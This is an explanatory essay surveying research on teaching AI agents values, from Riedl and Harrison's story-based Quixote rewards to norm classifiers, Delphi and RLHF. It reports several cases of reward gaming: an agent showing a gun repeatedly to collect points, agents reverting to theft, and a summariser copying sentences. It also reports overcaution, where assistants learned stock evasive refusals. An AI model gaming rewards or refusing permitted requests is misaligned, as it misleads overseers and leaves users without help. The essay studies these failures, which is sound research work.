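- John enters the bank, shows a gun, takes the money and leaves.
- John enters the bank, hands over a note, takes the money and leaves.

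They share the first node and then split, which makes seven nodes. "Takes the money" appears twice because each node represents the latest event and everything before it. Quixote adds the agent's position in the tree to its description of the current situation, so the reward can depend on events further back than the Atari predictor could take into account.

The reward rule for the robbery is simple:

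- an action that completes one of the next events in the tree earns 2 × sim(E, A), and moves the agent to that event's node;
- every other action earns −1.

With a similarity of 0.90, entering the bank earns 1.8 points.

Without the tree, the agent could collect these points again and again. Suppose entering and leaving the bank both occur in the stories and earn 1.8 points each time they happen. John could walk in and out forever. Harrison and Riedl used a discount factor of 0.9, which makes the endless walk worth 1.8 / (1 − 0.9) = 18 points. A complete robbery with seven such events in a row is worth about 9.4, so the agent would never rob the bank. With the tree, the first entry moves the agent to a node where only the next events earn points. If it leaves and enters again, it loses 2 points.

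The agent learns by Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted total that follows from taking action a in situation s. After every action it updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the actions available there. The learning rate α was 0.5, so each update moves the estimate halfway to the sum of the reward and the discounted value of the best next action. If the estimate for entering the bank is 0, the reward is 1.8 and the best next action has an estimated value of 1, the new estimate is 0.5 × (1.8 + 0.9) = 1.35. The agent mostly tried random actions at first, and did so less and less over 500,000 rounds of the scenario. Through this trial and error, it can also learn necessary steps that the stories leave out, such as crossing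 the street before John can enter the bank.

Quixote is a reward predictor only in a broad sense. It produces rewards from human data, but Harrison and Riedl construct the reward function from a corpus before training starts, and nobody adjusts it in response to what the agent does. If the agent finds a loophole, nobody is there to penalize it. On the other hand, the agent cannot influence storytellers who have already finished writing, which matters once agents can tamper with their data. Harrison and Riedl chose the values 2 and −1 because they "produced acceptable results in practice", so some feedback did enter informally when somebody judged those results.

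### What John learned

Robbery World has three characters (John, Sally and the police) and 97 possible actions, only one of which can happen at a time. A single policy controls all the characters. The scenario ends when John leaves with the money, is arrested or is killed.

Harrison and Riedl first trained two agents without stories. One received a reward for reaching any ending, and it had the police arrive at once and arrest John before he had taken anything. The other received a reward if John left with the money. In that run, John walked in, opened the cash register, took the money and left, while Sally and the police did nothing. Neither run matches any plot in the corpus. The first skips the events that lead up to the arrest, and in the second John deals with nobody, whereas in every story he deals with Sally or the police.

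The test for Quixote was whether the best sequence of actions it learned corresponded to one of the plots used in training, which Harrison and Riedl call being consistent. When they linked events to actions by hand, the policy passed. It also passed at all three thresholds for automatic matching, with very different amounts of material:

| Similarity threshold | Plots left | Nodes in the tree | Learned behaviour |
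|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | 11 | A robbery in which the police play no part |
| 0.7 | 52 | 117 | Much the same robbery as with matching by hand |
| 0.6 | 2,936 | 6,047 | John shows Sally his gun to complete many unrelated events |

A high threshold leaves few events, and plots that differed only in the deleted events become identical. The tree at a threshold of 0.6 has about 52 times as many nodes as the tree at 0.7. The smaller tree keeps training manageable, because the agent has to explore every branch. Harrison and Riedl take this reduction as some evidence that the method could scale to larger problems.

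At 0.8, the program found no match between the police's actions and the events that involve police. At 0.7, it missed the police's arrival and Sally taking the money from the register. The agent performed both actions anyway, presumably because later events that earned points depended on them.

None of the 97 actions corresponds to the event "John sees Sally", but at a threshold of 0.6 the program accepted showing Sally the gun as completing that event and many others. This is probably because the sentences share the names John and Sally, which get a lot of weight in word2vec sums. John could therefore show Sally the gun, move one node down the tree, and show it again for the next reward. The tree prevents an agent from being rewarded twice for the same event, but not from using one action to complete a whole series of events.

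Harrison and Riedl admit that most people would find this behaviour unnatural, although the policy is technically consistent. The test is weak because it checks the events credited to the agent, and so relies on the same faulty matching that produced the reward. Similarly, the robbery without police passed at 0.8 because the matching step had already removed the police from the plots used as the standard. In both cases the researchers noticed the fault only because they looked at what John actually did.

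### Buying and stealing

Harrison and Riedl also turned the pharmacy errand into a simulation, Pharmacy World, which they describe in the earlier of their two papers. The agent moves around a grid with a house, a bank, a clinic, a doctor's office and a pharmacy. It has to bring home medicine, preferably the strong kind, which it can buy only with money and a prescription. An examination at the clinic or the doctor's office fails a quarter of the time. The agent can also steal things, which takes fewer steps.

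Harrison and Riedl drew the plot graph for this test by hand instead of building it from crowdsourced stories, and they also linked its events to the simulation by hand. The graph generated 213 stories and a tree of 827 nodes. Each event on the agent's path earned 10 points multiplied by the share of stories that include it, and everything else earned −1. The trained agent went to the clinic, withdrew money from the bank and bought the strong medicine. If the first examination failed, it tried the doctor's office after the bank, and if that failed too, it bought the weak medicine. It never stole anything. The graph has no event for queueing, so the simulation tested only half of the example in the university's announcement.

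In *Learning from Stories*, Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl then asked 83 people to watch pairs of replays and say which agent acted more like a human. In 108 comparisons with an agent that was rewarded only for bringing medicine home, viewers chose Quixote's agent 74 times and the other 20 times. A third agent followed a script based on how three people had played the scenario, and viewers preferred it to Quixote's by 42 to 14, with 35 ties. The human players kept trying to get a prescription before they did anything else, while Quixote's agent stopped at the bank between two doctors because that was shorter. When the first examination succeeded, the two agents behaved identically, but 12 of 33 viewers still named one of them as more human, so some of these votes are noise. The viewers also judged how human the behaviour looked, not whether it was right.

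To test what happens when the link between stories and actions is imperfect, Harrison and colleagues deleted single events from the tree. Most deletions did no harm, but the agent started stealing when they removed the withdrawal of money or either of the two purchases. The stories had made paying worthwhile by rewarding it, and without that reward theft was again the quickest option.

The agent also went back to stealing when the automatic matching linked "buy strong drugs" to two actions, purchasing the drugs and picking them up. The agent has to ask for the drugs before it can purchase them, and asking loses it a point. If both actions earn 8 points, buying nets 7 and stealing nets 8. The agent will buy the drugs only if purchasing them earns over one point more than stealing them, so whether it steals depends on how precisely someone has set the rewards.

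A forum post, *[Link] Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, reports Riedl's explanation that Quixote has not learned the lesson "do not steal" but "simply prefers to not steal" after emulating its stories. This is a fair description, and it limits what the experiment can support. A person who understands why theft is wrong doesn't start stealing when a cash machine is out of order. Quixote's reward function does not represent the pharmacist's loss or the fact that the drugs belong to somebody.

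### Typical conduct and right conduct

The method that teaches an agent to pay at the pharmacy can also teach it to rob a bank, because Quixote learns how people expect a scenario to unfold, and bank robberies have conventions just as errands do. In the second study, John took the money without threatening anyone when he was trained without stories, but when he was trained with them at the lowest threshold, he kept showing Sally a gun.

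Harrison and Riedl present Robbery World as a way to create believable characters for games, in which a robber should behave like a robber. But the university's announcement describes a system that earns rewards for acting like the protagonist of a story rather than the antagonist. Quixote cannot tell a protagonist from an antagonist, and the protagonist of the 60 stories is John, the robber.

Riedl answered several objections of this kind in an interview for Science Friday's *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong* (2016). He said that when you ask people for very simple stories, they tend to tell the computer what should happen, such as characters standing in line, being polite and not stealing. That is plausible for errands, but "should" can refer to what is right or to what is likely, and Riedl moves within one sentence from what should happen to what the computer should expect to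 happen. The workers who described the robbery told the computer what to expect, as they had been asked to.

The interviewer brought up the fraudster Bernie Madoff, whose story is also part of the culture. Riedl replied that villains usually get their just deserts, so a system should in theory be able to learn that some behaviour ends badly. Quixote could not learn this, because it rewards the agent for every event that advances the plot, including an arrest. A human reader can learn from the ending what to think of John's conduct, but the agent is rewarded for reaching it as it would be for any other plot event.

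Riedl's other reply is that he expects the shootings and antiheroes that fill television to be a small minority of everything a society has written, and the most common patterns to reflect the values it cherishes. His own point about newspapers makes this doubtful. If storytellers leave out what everybody takes for granted, paying for medicine will be rare in fiction and robbery will be common. Frequency is a good guide in stories commissioned to be typical, but a culture does not produce such stories by itself. Even an accurate count would show only what people usually do or approve of, and a society that looks down on some of its members will have many stories in which that seems normal.

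In Vice's *If We Don't Want AI to Be Evil*, the bioethicist Jonathan Moreno calls the choice of stories a political question and sees no way to avoid filtering. Riedl is uncomfortable with curation because a curator claims to know better than all of society what is right. He would include everything, from the Bible to science fiction, and let the system find the average behaviour. He accepts that an agent for another society would need that society's stories. Yet his experiments depended on strict curation. The researchers picked one scenario at a time and either told the workers how to write or wrote the material themselves. Most of the moral content came from the choice of scenario. For example, the customers in the pharmacy stories are honest because the researchers chose an honest errand.

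Riedl called Quixote a primitive first step toward general moral reasoning, best suited to robots that have a limited purpose and must deal with people to achieve it. Riedl and Harrison also warn, in a sentence that Vice quotes, that an agent trained this way may still show "psychotic-appearing behavior" in extreme circumstances. The reward rule could cause this. Where no story applies, the agent loses one point for every action, so it goes back to looking for the shortest way to finish.

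In a later talk, summarised in the National Academies' *Use of Machine Learning for Privacy Ethics*, Riedl distinguished strong and weak forms of value alignment. The strong form would prevent a robot from ever doing harm, even unintentionally, which is close to the goal of the 2016 workshop paper. He now thought this nearly impossible. The weak form, in which a system shares people's values and acts in line with them, seemed more reasonable to him. He also described curated stories as a bottleneck and thought that learning conventions from the stories on the internet would require deep learning. Researchers later tried something similar by training language models to judge conduct described in ordinary text.

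## Can a model that reads text judge conduct in general?

Quixote needed a new set of stories for every task, and it could not tell a hero from a villain. Riedl, Harrison and their students next tried a classifier that reads a sentence about someone's behaviour and labels the behaviour acceptable or unacceptable. In principle, such a model can judge any act that people can describe, and its labels can guide an agent in situations that no story covers.

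### Goofus and Gallant

*Learning Norms from Stories* (Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2019) used text from *Goofus & Gallant*, a long-running comic strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights*. The two characters face the same everyday situations, and Gallant behaves properly while Goofus behaves improperly. The researchers could therefore label each action by who did it. They marked everything Gallant does as normative, their word for conduct that meets a society's expectations, and everything Goofus does as non-normative.

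They used only strips from 1995 to 2017, because the manners the comic teaches had changed over the decades, and they replaced the names with pronouns. This gave them 1,387 sentences, half for training and half for testing. The best classifier started from BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of general text. It labelled 90.8% of the test sentences correctly, compared with 61.4% before training on the comic. Twenty people who did the same task agreed with the comic 81.8% of the time. The model probably did better because it was trained on almost 700 examples of what this comic treats as proper, while the people had to go by their own sense of manners.

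A general judge also has to work on text from sources it wasn't trained on. Frazier and colleagues tested their models on sentences from *Plotto*, a 1928 handbook of plot ideas for writers, and from fan-written summaries of science fiction such as *Star Wars*. Crowdworkers labelled the sentences, and the researchers kept the 555 from *Plotto* and 445 from the summaries on which the workers largely agreed. Without further training, the best accuracy was 74.1% on *Plotto* and 73.1% on science fiction. Some training on the new material raised these figures to 83.8% and 87.4%.

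The *Plotto* result is weaker than it looks. The precision and recall figures in the paper imply that about three quarters of the *Plotto* sentences have the same label, so a program that always gave that label would have been right as often as BERT. BERT had still learned something that carried over, because it scored 0.34 on a measure where such a program scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. In the science fiction set, the more common label covers about 63% of the sentences, and the best model beat always guessing that label by ten points.

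Another problem is that Frazier and colleagues asked crowdworkers to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising in its context, which for science fiction meant the fictional universe. A bribe is unsurprising in a crime story, so this wording can lead workers to label usual conduct as right conduct, a confusion already present in Quixote. The classifier is also given only one sentence at a time, a limitation that the researchers acknowledge, and a sentence like "He took the money" could describe either a theft or someone being paid.

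### Manners and points

Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, used the classifier beside a task reward in three small text games, where the agent acts by choosing written commands:

- In Playground World, a child gets ready for a match and can help or annoy teammates along the way, though neither is necessary.
- In Superhero World, the hero has to stop a bank robbery. Beating an informant and shooting the robber takes fewer steps than asking questions and talking the robber into surrendering.
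- In Clerk World, a post office clerk earns points for stamping forms, and loses the chance to earn some of them by stopping to help a customer.

Two of their agents multiplied the rewards. The simpler one received

R = R_task × L_norm

where R_task is the reward from the game and L_norm is the classifier's score for how normative the action is. The other agent's multiplier was L_norm minus the score for non-normative. A third agent used policy shaping, which leaves the reward alone and uses the classifier to re-rank the available actions each time the agent chooses one.

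In Superhero World, multiplying worked well. Both of these agents almost always took the peaceful route, while an agent with only the task reward preferred the violent one. In Clerk World they hardly ever helped anybody, probably because helping a customer earns no task reward, and zero multiplied by any score is zero. The agent with policy shaping did help customers, but it reached only about 40% of the best task score. Al Nahian and colleagues point out that scaling the classifier's output would change this balance. Somebody would then have to decide how many forms can go unstamped for the sake of helping a customer, and a classifier that only labels acts as acceptable or unacceptable gives no basis for choosing that number.

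The results also depended on wording. To keep their own bias out of the games, the researchers had 50 crowdworkers describe the actions, and gave the classifier three sets of descriptions. With two of the sets, the superhero strongly preferred peaceful actions. With the third, the agent mixed peaceful and violent actions because the classifier had mislabelled some of the sentences. The classifier's average scores were close together, and they ranked walking south as worse than shooting the robbers. Shooting the robbers got 0.32 for normative and 0.29 for non-normative, while walking south got 0.28 and 0.37.

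### An artificial conscience

In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger test with 25 text adventures by the game company Infocom. Over six months, a team of students read more than 400,000 lines of source code and marked every morally significant event with a severity from 1 to 3, where theft is a 2 and murder a 3. In expert walkthroughs, 17.2% of the actions that earn points are immoral by these labels, so an agent that plays only for points learns to do some immoral things.

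The labels served mainly to measure behaviour. To steer the agents, Hendrycks and colleagues used RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, which they had trained on everyday moral judgements from their earlier benchmark, ETHICS. The agent learns by Q-learning, like Quixote's, but the conscience changes its estimates before it picks an action:

Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − γ · 1[f(a) > τ]

Here c is the context, a is the action, and f(a) is RoBERTa's score for how immoral the action is. The term in brackets equals 1 if that score exceeds the threshold τ, and 0 otherwise. The researchers set the penalty γ to 10, which rules out nearly anything the model flags. For example, if stealing a lamp has an estimated value of 3 and asking for it has a value of 1, a flag on stealing lowers its value to −7, so the agent asks for the lamp instead.

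In this set-up RoBERTa is not a reward predictor. It vetoes actions, and the agent still learns its estimates from the game's points alone. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried the alternative of subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each action the model flagged. For comparison, they ran both versions with the students' labels in place of the model:

| Player | Immorality per episode | Share of the available score |
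|---|---|---|
| Agent without a conscience | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Penalty in the reward, from the model | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Veto, from the model | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Penalty in the reward, from the students' labels | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Veto, from the students' labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Expert's walkthrough | 14.12 | 100% |

Immorality is the total severity of the agent's harmful acts towards others. The model's veto reduced it by 39%. The paper also gives 64%, which does not fit its results. Two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, account for about half of the reduction, and the agent behaved worse with the veto in three of the 25 games.

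The score barely changed, and Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a conscience need not reduce performance. But these agents earned less than 4% of the available points, so their scores had little room to fall. The researchers note that players who get further may have to do more harm to advance. A veto could then stop a capable agent at the first theft the plot requires.

The much better results with the students' labels suggest that the moral model was the weak part. It answered 63.4% of questions correctly on a hard test of everyday morality, and it read only the command, turned into a sentence that starts with "I". Nobody could tell from "I take the lamp" whose lamp it is. A penalty in the reward has an advantage here because it comes after the action and could take the consequences into account.

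### Rewarding likeness to one story

A veto stops an agent from stealing but gives it no reason to be considerate. Peng, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Story Shaping*, a paper that Riedl co-wrote, return to rewarding what happens in a story, and need only one story of a few sentences. A program breaks it down into triples such as (You, DRINK, coffee), and a second program does the same for what happens in the game. The agent's reward is then

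r′ = r + α · nρ + β · rᵉ

where r is the game's own reward, n is the number of new triples that match the story, ρ is the reward for each match, and rᵉ is a bonus for exploring. The weights α and β set how much the two extras count.

In *9:05*, a game about getting to work in the morning, an ordinary agent won in 7.25 steps on average. An agent trained with a reward based on a story about breakfast and a shower took 16.30 steps, and both won every time. The story agent scored 3.90 out of 4 for common sense and the ordinary agent scored 0.40, but this score is the same reward the story agent was trained on. The human ratings are better evidence. When asked which transcript showed more common sense, 64% of participants chose the story agent and 9% chose the ordinary one. The figures were 67% and 8% in a shopping game, and 54% and 23% in a game about seeing a doctor, where the difference was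 not statistically significant. Each comparison had only a little over ten raters.

Stories written by ChatGPT also worked, even when they mentioned things the game did not contain. This takes far less work than collecting sixty stories and building a tree, but the triples do not record the order of events, so the agent learns only the order that the game enforces. If a simulated pharmacy let customers leave with their medicine and pay later, the story reward would not make the agent pay first.

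Peng and colleagues also gave agents stories about a thief, a thug, a bum and an adventurer, and between 58% and 73% of participants recognised the intended character. The method makes an agent's behaviour resemble whatever story it is given, so the person who picks the story still makes the judgement about conduct.

### Delphi

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) tried to build a general judge of conduct on a far larger scale in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* Their model, Delphi, takes a short description of any act and returns a judgement such as "it's rude". They trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements about everyday situations, more than a thousand times as many examples as the comic provided. A public demo received over four million queries.

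Delphi matched the crowdworkers' answers on 92.8% of unseen examples from the Norm Bank. It also handled many changes of context. It labeled killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong. It labeled throwing a ball okay, throwing a metal ball dangerous, and throwing a meatball rude.

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, compare Delphi with general language models. GPT-3 matched the crowdworkers 60.2% of the time and GPT-4, from 2023, 79.5%. They take the gap as a sign that such models need explicit moral teaching. Part of the gap probably comes from unfamiliarity with the test, since GPT-3 rose to 82.8% when its prompt included some examples. Delphi reached 86.9% after training on 0.1% of the examples, but a test on the same collection cannot show whether that small sample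 conveys most of everyday morality or just how these crowdworkers answer this kind of question.

The public soon found that Delphi's judgments could change with wording that should not have mattered. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reports that it judged "becoming a robot" bad but "becoming a cyborg" acceptable. In Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi rates spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children as reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million as okay, and only $15 billion as wasteful. Users also drew racist and sexist verdicts from the site, which added a disclaimer within days. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes Jiang and colleagues admitting a weakness with unlawful acts, with the example that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light. An agent rewarded by a model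 like this could gain more reward by changing how it describes an act than by changing the act.

### Does Delphi describe or prescribe?

Jiang and colleagues presented Delphi as a model of descriptive ethics, meaning that it predicts what people judge to be right without claiming that those people are correct. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, reject this label. They argue that a moral judgement is a claim about how things ought to be, so a system that produces such judgements creates and reinforces norms whatever its makers call it. In their view, a descriptive project would measure opinions and compare its results with surveys. They also point out that the Delphi team spoke of a "moral textbook" for machines, which a descriptive project would not need.

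Some of their objections concern the data. Delphi's answer to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is "it's bad", which is health advice. Its answer is "you shouldn't" both for a Mormon who drinks coffee and for a pregnant woman who does, although the first rule is religious and the second medical. An earlier version of the critique, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), objects that Jiang and colleagues claimed diverse moral views without evidence that their crowdworkers differed in age, gender or background. All the source datasets also drew on Reddit to some degree.

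Talat and colleagues' main objection is that even with better data and perfect training, Delphi could only reproduce a poll of the people who supplied the data, at the time they supplied it. Ethics develops through debate and dissent from accepted norms, and an average of existing opinions cannot replace that process. Nobody can hold a model responsible for its verdicts, either. They conclude that such systems are unsafe at any level of accuracy.

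In 2025 Jiang and colleagues made narrower claims. They described Delphi as predicting the judgements of US participants, reported that most of the crowdworkers were educated and white, and released the Norm Bank without endorsing its contents. They still defended learning from examples, because abstract rules are hard to apply when they conflict, as when a lie would spare a loved one's feelings, and because using many other people's judgements leaves less room for the researchers' own values. They cited as a precedent the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to look for common patterns in many people's judgements of particular cases. Rawls later added that principles of justice must be able to correct those patterns. Jiang and colleagues agreed that Delphi needs such correction, because a model trained on a crowd's judgements also learns the prejudices its members share.

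For a reward predictor, Talat and colleagues have the stronger argument. A prediction of what American crowdworkers would say is a description when it is only reported in a table of results. Once developers use it to reward an agent, it becomes a prescription for how the agent should act. By 2022, other researchers had already used Delphi this way to align game-playing agents with social norms, as Jiang and colleagues report. The appeal to Rawls also leaves open who chooses the correcting principles. Developers of language models later wrote such principles themselves and used them to produce comparisons.

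### Training on stories about AI

In all the systems above, the model that judges conduct is separate from the agent, or at least from the part that learns the task. But an agent can now be a language model itself, so text about good conduct can shape it directly. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of documents. This process doesn't score how good an action is, so it doesn't involve a reward predictor.

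*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested whether the way those documents describe AI affects the finished model's behavior. The researchers trained a set of language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and varied only the text about AI systems. Discussion of misaligned AI, which acts against what people want, could make the resulting model less aligned. Adding many synthetic examples of AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations notably improved alignment, and adding them only late in pretraining was an efficient way to get this benefit.

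The effect persisted after the researchers trained the models on example answers and then on comparisons, using a method that adjusts the language model directly, again without a separate reward predictor. Models first trained on more text about well-behaved AI were still better aligned than models that had only the later training. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of finished commercial models would be, because only the text about AI varied. But the models are small by 2026 standards, and the researchers designed the alignment test themselves.

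*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) compares teaching such lessons through ordinary documents with teaching them through the question-and-answer examples that developers use for instruction tuning. Its evidence favours documents for making values robust. The researchers concede that the comparison is imperfect, because fully training the models both ways would have taken too much computing power.

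These experiments bear on Riedl's 2016 worry that stories worth telling are outliers. An AI system that does its job honestly makes a poor story, so text that people write unprompted may well contain too many AI systems that turn against their makers. Riedl and Harrison got around the same problem by asking people for dull stories about errands. The synthetic documents serve the same purpose, although somebody still has to decide what a well-behaved AI does in them.

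Dropping the predictor also makes mistakes harder to trace. When Quixote's agent kept showing Sally the gun, Harrison and Riedl could look up which action had earned which reward and find the faulty match. Hendrycks and colleagues could replace their moral model with the students' labels and see how much of the harm came from the model's mistakes. A language model that has learned its values from millions of documents has no separate predictor to inspect or replace, so developers have to infer its values from its behavior.

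## How were reward predictors extended to language models?

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied the 2017 method to text and kept most of it. They reasoned that people will probably need natural language to give an AI system complex goals, which is similar to Riedl and Harrison's reason for using stories.

### From clips to texts

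A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it can serve as the policy. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token. The Atari predictor rewarded every step, but a predictor for text takes the prompt x and the whole answer y and returns one score, r(x, y). It can therefore give a low score to an answer whose last sentence contradicts its first. The Bradley–Terry model still links these scores to people's choices, using one score per answer instead of a sum over steps.

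Ziegler and colleagues built their predictor from a copy of a pretrained language model, replacing its output layer with a small untrained one that returns a number. The copy already contains a great deal of information about how words are used, so it mainly has to learn from the comparisons which texts people prefer. The Atari network, by contrast, started untrained and had to learn from the comparisons both how to interpret the screen and what people wanted.

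A predictor trained on ordinary sentences can give high scores to strange ones. In one test, Ziegler and colleagues used a classifier of product reviews as the reward for cheerful writing and put no limit on how far the policy could change. It wrote strings like "flowed instantly easily easily easily". They prevented this by subtracting a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

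Here π(y|x) is the probability the model in training gives the answer, ρ(y|x) is the probability the original model gives it, and β controls the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. Training maximises the average of R over prompts and answers. Suppose an answer scores 2, and training has made it 148 times as likely as before. The natural logarithm of 148 is about 5, so with β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.5 and the agent receives a reward of 1.5.

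For any β there is a best possible policy, which Ziegler and colleagues give as

π*(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Suppose the original model gives a formal answer 90% of the time and a friendly one 10% of the time, and the predictor scores the formal answer 0 and the friendly one 1. The best policy gives the friendly answer about 45% of the time with β = 0.5, and more than 99.9% of the time with β = 0.1. It never gives an answer that the original model would never write, however high its score.

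The penalty also supplies part of the goal. In the writing tasks, people judged only style, and Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The original model learned coherence from ordinary human writing, which therefore acts as a second source of data alongside the comparisons.

### The summariser that copied

Ziegler and colleagues started from a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model. Workers hired through the data-labelling company Scale AI read an excerpt from a book and picked the best of four continuations. Showing four at once gave more information for the time spent reading each excerpt. Labellers preferred the model trained on 5,000 such choices to the original in 88% of cases when the goal was a happy continuation, and in 86% when it was a vivid description. For happy continuations, they also preferred it in 77%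 of cases to a model trained with the review classifier, so their choices contained information about happy stories that product reviews did not.

Summaries went less well, although the preference figures were even higher. Labellers preferred the summaries of a model trained with 60,000 labels to ones written by people 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% of the time on news articles. But the model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. Compared with the trained model, labellers slightly preferred a program that simply copied the first three sentences.

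Labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries from each model on each dataset. The copying model's summaries were accurate in 26 cases for Reddit and 29 for news, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human summaries. But accuracy alone does not explain why labellers preferred copied summaries to human-written ones. The researchers suspect that some labellers looked for copied sentences as a quick way to confirm accuracy. Labels arrived continuously during training, so a careless worker's answers could affect the reward predictor before anyone noticed.

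They warn that evaluating a model with the same labellers who trained it shows only that the model fits the labellers' judgements, not that those judgements capture what matters.

A programming error accidentally tested the predictor by reversing the sign of the reward. The error also affected the penalty in a way that kept the model's English fluent. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and found out when training had finished. The predictor had evidently learned what labellers disliked well enough that training on the reversed reward produced it.

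Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried again with Reddit posts and put much of their effort into the labelling. They collected comparisons in batches, gave labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback, and answered questions in a chat room. Labellers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). The final dataset contains 64,832 comparisons.

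People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the users' summaries, the figure was 43%. Part of the advantage came from the trained models writing longer summaries. After a correction for length, people still preferred summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter version to the users' own about 65% of the time.

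### From summaries to any request

A good summary is a fairly narrow goal. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, collected requests that OpenAI's customers had typed into its models, from story ideas to questions about code, and trained a series of models called InstructGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the human data:

- For about 13,000 prompts, they wrote the answer themselves, and GPT-3 learned to imitate these demonstrations.
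- For 33,000 prompts, they ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons, which train the predictor.

Reinforcement learning then used another 31,000 prompts without any human labels. Ouyang and colleagues kept the penalty for drift. The training had made the model worse at some standard language tests, so they also added a term that rewards it for still predicting ordinary text well.

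Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. They chose the largest InstructGPT model's answers over GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. In tasks such as summarising, where answers should contain only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%.

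However, the researchers told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when judging the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because this was what the researchers "really care about". They said that training a model to refuse requests would have needed difficult decisions, which they left for later. The resulting models usually follow an instruction even when it could cause harm, which the researchers call perhaps the models' greatest limitation. Putting helpfulness first in training probably contributed to this. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size.

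Some instructions also had side effects. The contractors were told to reward humility about what can be known. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict the result accurately and listed several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the reward predictor had learned to reward hedging in general.

### Helpful and harmless

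*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, examined the conflict that Ouyang and colleagues had postponed. The researchers collected two separate sets of comparisons from conversations with 52-billion-parameter language models. For one set, crowdworkers asked for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn. For the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. The main data contained about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmfulness comparisons. The researchers did not define helpfulness or harm, and mostly let the crowdworkers use their own intuitions.

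A predictor trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other. A likely reason is that a refusal can be the worst reply to a request for a recipe and the best reply to a request for help with a robbery. A predictor trained on both sets learned to distinguish these situations, and larger predictors handled different proportions of the two sets better. Because the predictor's input includes the request as well as the reply, it can favor helping in one case and refusing in another. Comparisons can therefore convey some values that depend on context.

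The assistant also learned some unwanted habits from the comparisons. It often gave stock refusals to sensitive questions, because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. This part of the data recorded only how harmful a reply was, and an evasive reply does no harm. The researchers wanted the assistant to explain its objections. They could have collected new comparisons under new instructions, but they chose to write down what they wanted instead.

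### Written principles as data

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced human comparisons about harm with comparisons made by a language model. People wrote the principles, called the "constitution", in two sets of 16, one for each of the method's two stages.

The first stage gives the policy a better starting point. A model trained only to be helpful answers a harmful request, for example by naming an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi. The researchers then ask it to criticise its answer according to one of the principles, and to rewrite the answer. After several rounds, they train a language model on the rewritten answers.

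The second stage trains the predictor. The new model writes two answers to each prompt. Another language model reads the conversation, a randomly chosen principle and the two answers, labelled A and B. One principle is to choose the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probabilities this second model gives to the letters A and B, scaled to add up to 1, become the label. For example, the predictor might learn from 0.8 and 0.2, whereas a human choice would have given 1 and 0.

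Bai and colleagues produced 182,831 comparisons this way and mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. They trained one predictor on both sets and used the same reinforcement learning as before.

Bai and colleagues also asked the second model to reason step by step before it chose, which made larger models noticeably better at picking the right answer in a test of 438 comparisons. But after reasoning, the model usually gave probabilities close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on such labels gave more extreme answers. They got better results when they limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, so that no label could express more than a slight preference.

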